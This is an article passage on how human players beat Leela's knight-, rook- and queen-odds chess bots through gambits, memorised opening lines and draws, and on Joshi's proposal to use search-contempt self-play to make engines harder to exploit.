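Navara and Smerdon beat engines at knight odds by exchanging pieces and keeping the position quiet. The Lichess player ArnieChipmunk did the opposite, and describes the result in *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*. ArnieChipmunk had already beaten the Leela Knight Odds bot when it played without its g1-knight, by answering 1.e4 with 1...e5 and playing sharp lines. The player then tried the same approach against the bot without its b1-knight, but had to wait for a chance because this version opened with 1.e4 even less often.

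The chosen opening was the Philidor Countergambit (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 3.d4 f5), which has a terrible reputation when White has all the pieces. ArnieChipmunk had published an article about it in 2020 and thought Black's big pawn centre might support a counterattack if White lacked a knight. The bot replied 4.dxe5, which allowed a rook sacrifice, beginning with 6...Bc5, that the 1850s American player Morphy had worked out. The first few attempts failed badly. In the game ArnieChipmunk won, even a rook endgame with three extra passed pawns took dozens more moves.

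According to ArnieChipmunk, the knight-odds bot follows ordinary opening theory, whereas the rook-odds and queen-odds bots avoid it. This approach works for the knight-odds bot in closed positions, but in open ones a patient opponent can find a decisive advantage by trial and error.

Sharp positions normally favour the engine because the human has to solve new problems with the clock running, but preparation lets the human solve them in advance. For a dozen moves or so, the bot faces an opponent who plays far better than the human-like networks it trained against. Those networks probably played the Philidor Countergambit very rarely, and the rook sacrifice hardly ever. The bot may therefore have been in trouble because both the opponent and the position were unusual. This is one win after several failures, so the gambit is far from a guaranteed refutation.

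### Memorised openings

In November 2024, Blass wrote in Kaufman's thread about a more dependable method against the queen-odds bot, which was to prepare his opening from earlier games. He already knew the first seven moves of his latest game, and the bot always seemed to reply to him in the same way from the fourth move on. This preparation either won the game straight out of the opening or increased his advantage. He decided to stop playing the bot, partly because it was too easy to prepare for.

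A network with a fixed search can be expected to repeat its moves unless the operators add randomness. The original knight-odds settings in Leela Chess Zero used a temperature of 2.0, which decreased over the first six moves. At that temperature, a bot choosing between a move with 10 visits and one with 90 has a one-in-four chance of playing the first. Once the temperature reaches zero, the bot always plays the move with the most visits, so it usually plays the same move in the same position.

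In the bot's first weeks, its operators added a three-move opening book to vary its play while avoiding bad moves, according to *LeelaKnightOdds* (Kaufman and Blass, 2023). A year later, Kaufman answered Blass's complaint by promising to change the book and perhaps the settings and the network. He thought queen odds might need a higher temperature than the smaller handicaps.

More variety in the bot's play makes memorisation slower but doesn't fix a bad line. If the bot enters a line in one game out of 20, a player who has prepared for it needs about 20 games to get it. Halving that frequency raises the wait to about 40 games, which is little deterrent when games are free and unrated. Randomness also makes the bot somewhat weaker, because it sometimes plays a move that its search rates as worse. Kaufman fixes losing lines by removing them from the book, but only after someone has found them.

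A new network is a more thorough remedy, since its replies may differ throughout the game. In July 2025, in the thread where M ANSARI had reported the bot's blunders, Kaufman announced that the queen-odds bot had just switched from the network it had used since November to a new one. Right after the change, the bot won three of four games at 3'+0" against Ehlvest, once ranked fifth in the world, but Kaufman was not yet sure that the new network was stronger. Players have to recheck their old lines after such a change, but they can then start looking for weaknesses in the new network.

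Players' access to the network also matters. Anyone could have downloaded the old queen-odds network and practiced against it, but the knight-and-rook network was private, so players preparing for it had to rely on games against the bot.

The bots' overall results don't show how much preparation helps. According to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, people tend to stop or move to a harder handicap once they win regularly, while losing players keep going. People may also copy the bot's fast play or resign early, because the games are unrated. All of this would make the bot seem stronger than it is. One commenter with a Lichess blitz rating of about 2470 lost the first few games at queen odds, then gradually worked out how to play and passed 50% after about 70 games at 5'+3". The commenter stopped on reaching that score, so the final percentage is slightly inflated, but the improvement fits the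 accounts of Blass and ArnieChipmunk. Kaufman thinks players who memorise lines are offset in the totals by others who play when tired or don't care about the result.

### Draws

A bot that is losing should accept a draw by repetition if it expects to score less than half a point by playing on. But the expected score depends on the opponent, whose rating the network does not receive. Restrepo, who drew three games at rook odds, was rated 2082. By Kaufman's estimate, a player needs a blitz rating of about 3050 to score evenly at that handicap, so the bot's expected score against Restrepo was above 99% at the start. Even in a much worse position, it would probably have done better to avoid the draw. The network's evaluation reflects the opponents in its training games, who were presumably much stronger than Restrepo.

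The bot also doesn't take the clock into account. In one game with one minute per player, the queen-odds bot allowed a repetition when its opponent had 15.2 seconds left, although it could have kept playing and probably won on time.

Other draws happen because the pawns are locked and the bot can't break through. In a one-minute game that Restrepo posted in November 2024, the queen-for-knight bot avoided repeating the position, but Restrepo had locked the pawns. From move 30 he moved only his king, mostly between a7 and b8. The bot moved its own king around the board and twice pushed a pawn, which restarted the count for the rule that ends a game after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. The game was drawn on move 134. A higher expected score would not have helped the bot at that stage, because it needed to keep the position open much earlier.

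Kaufman's main remedy was to give the rook-odds bot a network trained for rook odds, which he expected to be "far less willing" to give up draws. This addresses at least part of the cause, because a network trained at knight odds would rate most positions without a rook as clearly worse than a draw, while one trained at rook odds would rate the starting position as closer to even. In its first roughly 50 games against players rated over 2400, the bot drew two and lost one, to the Norwegian grandmaster Jon Ludvig Hammer. But the following summer, Nakamura drew five of his 14 games at rook odds.

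Other remedies made draws less attractive to the human players without changing how the bot plays. The bots' leaderboard began to count draws at half weight, so that four draws equalled a win and a loss. A poster in Kaufman's thread complained that a player who draws one game in two and loses the other, for a score of 25%, would then rank below someone who wins one game in five. The complaint is correct, since at half weight the first player's score falls to about 17%, below the second player's 20%. A defender of the rule called it arbitrary, like three points for a win in soccer, but thought it would discourage drawish play and the use of very fast games to collect draws. Restrepo stopped playing in protest. The plus score required in the 2026 challenges also made draws less attractive.

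### Search-contempt as a defence against exploitation

Joshi suggests that self-play with search-contempt might expose an engine's weaknesses during training, before people find them. That could make engines less vulnerable to adversarial attack, meaning play designed to exploit a particular engine's errors. Joshi cites work on attacks that beat superhuman Go programs.

The argument builds on Joshi's example of the misjudged pawn move to d6. With a low visit limit, self-play keeps reaching positions that score well in a short search but not in a long one, and the results of those games can correct the network. Joshi calls this a "self-adversarial attack".

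The paper doesn't test whether this makes a network harder to exploit, since Joshi neither trained a network with search-contempt nor attacked one. The closest experiment compared the playing strength of two ways of generating training games, in a 100-game match at 1,000 nodes a move. Search-contempt with a limit of 5 and a low temperature won 37 games, drew 46 and lost 17 against PUCT with a high temperature, a lead of 70 Elo with a sampling error of about 25. The result suggests that search-contempt can produce enough decisive games for training with less loss of playing strength.

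Joshi also sketches a possible training schedule, describing its figures as speculative. Training would start with 1,000 nodes a move and a limit of 5, and the network would be updated after about 3,000 games. The limit would then rise to keep about half the games drawn. After about 30,000 games, the number of nodes would double and the process would repeat.

Search-contempt would probably find some weaknesses and miss others, because it depends on a difference between a short search and a long one. If both misjudge a position in the same way, the method is not especially likely to steer games towards it. The self-play opponent also uses the same network, so it may fail to punish the mistake, and the game can end without correcting the evaluation. An attacker would look for these positions, where even the engine's full search goes wrong.

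Another weakness is the limited variety of openings. Joshi measured how many of the 100 games in each set were still identical after a given number of moves. Search-contempt produced about as much repetition as PUCT at the same temperature, so Joshi would still use temperature to vary the games. A program trained this way might never try an opening like the Philidor Countergambit, because the unusual positions it reaches come from openings it already plays.

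The suggestion applies only to training. During a match, search-contempt can make an engine easier to exploit, as the queen-odds bot's one-move blunders show. An engine trained with search-contempt would presumably use ordinary PUCT against an opponent trying to exploit it.

To test the idea, a researcher could train two networks from the same starting point with the same amount of computation, one on PUCT games and the other on search-contempt games. The researcher would then train an attacking program against a fixed copy of each and compare how many games the attacker needed before it won regularly. The two networks would have to be about equally strong in ordinary play, because otherwise the search-contempt network might resist the attack better simply because it was the stronger player.
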